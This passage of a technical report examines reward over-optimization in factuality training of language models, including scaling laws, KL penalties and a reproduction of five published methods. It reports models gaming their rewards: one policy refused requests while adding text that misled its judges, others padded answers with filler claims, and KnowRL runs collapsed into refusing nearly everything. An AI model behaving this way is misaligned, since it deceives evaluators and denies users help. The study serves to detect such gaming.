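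Response length is also worth logging, but it can mislead by itself. *Only Say What You Know* trains a model to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable ones. After this training, Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter, but its average F1 was several points higher. The claim counts would have shown that the model was mostly dropping mistakes.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

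Over-optimization means that the measured reward keeps rising while performance on the true goal falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

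Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. The gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak's d in the first case and at 2.7 times in the second. The decline after the peak is gradual. A reinforcement learning run that goes to twice the best d still keeps 61% of the maximum gain, so a developer who checks regularly has time to react.

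The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for best-of-n results on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a KL limit found with best-of-n doesn't apply to it. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. If quality began to drop at a reward of 0.90 in a best-of-n test before training, the run deserves a closer look when its reward approaches 0.90.

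The same pattern appears without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove the decline.

Training the proxy on more data postpones the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a rule that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The rule applies to rewards learned from comparisons, such as a preference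 model. A developer can't use it to decide how long to train on factual precision, because padding raises precision however good the checker is.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with language models as judges. They trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the ratings of a much larger model, then trained policies against these judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies reached the top score while the larger model's ratings of them fell, and using bigger judges only delayed the fall.

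Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did well with the larger model too. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of them, a Llama model, and found that in every case it declined the request and added text that misled judges into approving. The same model won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. An outside judge can therefore help detect gaming but can also miss it, so somebody should read a few dozen high-scoring responses at each major checkpoint.

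### What a KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty works best against text that the starting model almost never writes. Suppose a closing paragraph of ten obvious statements raises an answer's precision from 0.60 to 0.80. The best policy under the penalty has exp(0.20/β) times the starting model's odds of adding the paragraph. The table gives the share of answers that end up with the paragraph, for a starting model that adds it often and for one that hardly ever does.

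| Strength of the penalty, β | Paragraph in 5% of answers at the start | Paragraph in 0.01% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28% | 0.07% |
| 0.04 | 89% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 69% |

At β = 0.04, the penalty nearly excludes the rare paragraph but lets the familiar one take over. The penalty does not depend on the direction of change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also notes, so a real improvement worth 0.20 would spread exactly as fast as the padding. The penalty offers little protection against general remarks, hedges and short answers, because they are common in ordinary model output.

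When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, it acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with and without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not stop models from gaming judges that score without reasoning. But Roit and colleagues' summarizers became shorter and more extractive as the penalty weakened, so its strength can still affect how far a model takes an exploit.

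Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. Factual precision never exceeds 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. But it can be gamed without enormous errors, as Pham and colleagues' one-sentence answers showed.

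The theory behind the penalty treats each prompt separately, but a real policy shares parameters across prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the effects of this sharing in a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. At the start, 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems taught the model to avoid that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

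Multiplication and biographies are very different tasks, but the mechanism probably matters in both. The checker accepts "she is a person" for everyone but an invented prize for few people, if any, so every prompt in the training set would reinforce the habit of writing statements like the first. Li and colleagues also found that two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors could produce trained models whose accuracy differed by 38 points. They advise first fixing the errors that the model repeats across prompts.

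*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests another safeguard, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely alter the reward, because a reward model tends to be more accurate there. It did better than a KL penalty in several experiments, but none of them used a factuality reward.

The developer can save checkpoints and stop training when the win rate or the number of relevant supported claims has declined over several of them. The best earlier checkpoint then needs a test on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate (the winner's curse).

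### Five methods, retrained

Published gains in factuality are a test of how well developers have done all this. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains reported for five methods. Three of these are already familiar from this report, namely FactAlign, KnowRL and the reward of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The fourth, FLAME, fine-tunes a model partly on its own answers to factual questions and then applies DPO, with preference pairs ranked by factual precision. The fifth, FAITH, estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows an answer, adds this estimate to the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on the estimate.

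They first followed each method's original setup as closely as the released material allowed.

| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score compared with ordinary DPO (points) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 after retraining (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
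| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Precision without its retrieval stage (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

No method reproduced completely, though some of the failures have ordinary explanations. The FactAlign run lacked the general preference data that the original gain depended on. FLAME's reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues substituted others. KnowRL's number did reproduce, but only because the model declined most questions.

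For a fair comparison, they then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights that take less compute to train than the whole model. The table below gives the results for 490 biographies. The last two columns count only supported claims that a language model also labeled as relevant, and F1 uses K = 20.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision (%) | Precision, filtered (%) | F1, filtered (%) |
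|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain very few claims, with an average of only 0.4 supported ones. This was mainly caused by the supervised stage rather than the reward. That stage trained the model on the short answers of quiz datasets, and its biographies shrank from 274 words to 3. Checking the model after each stage would have revealed this before any reinforcement learning.

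Results on short questions were no better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 41.6% correctly. FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%, while the others stayed within two points of the untrained model. On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it attempted fewer, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

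### How much filler did training add?

For the methods that give long answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler. Filtering it out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general prompts. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims. In one printed answer, from a first run without the judge term, the model writes that it has no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explains what garden designers do and names some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factual precision. The judge term would have changed little, because losing the comparison lowers the reward by only 0.1.

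Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their figures show that the reward favors filler, but they are weaker evidence that training increased the amount of filler. Filtering lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model, more than for any trained model. FactGRPO's precision fell by 4.1 points, and 36% of its biographies contained filler, the bottom of the range. General prompts show a slight sign of the expected effect, with about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims being irrelevant, compared with 20% for the untrained model.

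The training may have been too light to show more gaming, since a policy that has hardly raised its own reward can't have learned much about gaming it. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. In all five methods, the stage after supervised fine-tuning changed long-form precision and F1 by less than three points. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own.

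### The refusal collapses

With KnowRL, by contrast, several runs ended up refusing almost everything. Its reward favors answering only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and this small model's chance is usually far lower. The table shows the refusal rate, in percent, for each fifth of training.

| Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage first, settings from the paper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
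| No supervised stage, settings from the paper | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| The same, with a bug in the fact check repaired | 7.4 | 15.2 | 82.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| No supervised stage, settings from the released code | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Supervised stage first, settings from the released code | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The released code sets a learning rate ten times as high as the paper does, and every run with it collapsed. At the lower rate, whether a run collapsed depended on the supervised stage, which had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% in an early test. The incentive to refuse was the same in every run, but a model that hardly ever refuses gives GRPO few refusals to reinforce.

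The bug had removed a marker from the text sent to the fact checker, which left the checker with 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. Fixing the bug did not help, and refusals became dominant sooner.

Tracking the refusal rate would have exposed most of these collapses early. In three of the four, the rate was still around 15% in the second fifth of training. The reward would not have exposed them, because a refusal scores well. The stable run is no guarantee either, since KnowRL's released model refused almost everything and nobody outside the original team can inspect how its training went.

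### How far the score depends on the measurement

Differences between the methods were mostly a few points. Changes in the measurement often moved the scores by more.

The choice of evidence made the largest difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that answer at length. FLAME and FactGRPO also went from ranking below the untrained model to ranking above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

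F1@K also depends on which models are in the pool that sets K. For biographies, K was 5 when the pool included five variants of FAITH, with their tiny answers, and 29 when it held a single model. The same responses from the untrained model had an F1 of 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. Adding poor models to the comparison can therefore make every model look better.

The claim extractor also adds noise. Two scoring runs on the same responses returned identical lists of claims less than half the time. In the FactAlign reproduction, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave F1 values 1.5 points apart, more than half the released model's 2.7-point gain. That gain became convincing only when Amatya and colleagues scored both models in one session on the same 190 prompts and compared them prompt by prompt, which gave a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2 points.

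The choice of judge also matters for short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels and raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. The large losses of FAITH and FactGRPO remained, so those two findings are fairly robust to the choice of judge.

In the human check of 300 claims, both annotators judged that 24 items, such as bare song titles, were not claims at all. They agreed with each other 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. When they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time, so it was about as consistent with them as they were with each other.

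Most of its errors, however, were supported claims that it rejected. In the untrained model's biographies, 12.0 out of 27.6 claims were marked as supported, or 43%. In the checked sample, 97% of the claims marked as supported and 35% of the rest really had support. If the same rates hold for the biographies, the real share would be about 62%. The estimate is rough because the sample was deliberately balanced and the rates cover only claims on which the annotators agreed. Still, the 19-point correction is far larger than any method's effect on long answers. Training that shifted a model towards well-documented facts could raise the score without making the model more accurate.

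### How much weight the negative result can bear

The study used one model with 8 billion parameters, adapters instead of full training, four English datasets and a single run per method. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they ran FactGRPO for only 400 steps, a tenth of the published budget, so their result is not a test of the method itself. The model trained with FLAME had to learn from answers written by a different, larger model, although FLAME is designed to use the model's own answers. Only one of the five original teams had replied to questions about discrepancies. Two members of the research team did the human labeling.

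*Only Say What You Know* also reports contrary evidence: a reward of the FactGRPO type improved the same Llama model but not the two smaller Qwen3 models. Llama's F1 on biographies rose from 48.2 to 55.0, and Qwen3-14B gained 1.7 points on average. These scores give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, so some of the improvement could come from filler.

The two papers suggest that, with enough training, a reward of this kind can raise VeriScore results on some models, but that the size of the gain doesn't transfer reliably. The faults Amatya and colleagues found in the rewards and metrics don't depend on how long they trained.

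### Reading a claimed gain

FactGRPO's biography row contains the only statistically significant gain over the untrained model that doesn't come from nearly empty answers. After filtering, its F1 rose from 32.5% to 34.2%. The checklist below applies to any claimed improvement in factuality, and the right-hand column shows the results for this one.

| Question | FactGRPO on biographies |
|---|---|
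| How did the claim counts change? | Supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.1, unsupported ones from 15.6 to 15.3 |
| Does the gain survive a relevance filter? | Yes, and it is significant only with the filter |
| How do refusals and empty answers count? | Answers without claims get zero, but the study left out a few responses that never reached an answer |
| Does a judge from outside the training prefer the new answers? | Not tested; the training judge preferred them about a third of the time |
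| Does the gain hold for another K? | No, it loses significance at K = 23 |
| Does it hold with other evidence? | Yes, precision is significantly higher with Wikipedia |
| Is it larger than the noise? | Significant across prompts, but from one training run |
| Did the reward cause it? | Probably not; before filtering, F1 was 39.4% after the supervised stage and 38.3% after reinforcement learning |
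| What became worse? | Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1% |

The first answer looks inconsistent with a higher F1, since the model states fewer correct facts and makes almost as many mistakes. The explanation is probably that F1@K caps recall at 1 for each response. With K = 20, a biography with 30 supported claims and another with none average 0.50 recall, while two with 12 each average 0.60. FactGRPO's biographies may be more even in length and quality than the untrained model's.

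That could be useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than making a model more factual, and the supervised stage explains it at least as well as the reward does. A developer choosing between the two models for general use would have good reason to keep the untrained one, because the trained one scored lower on TruthfulQA.
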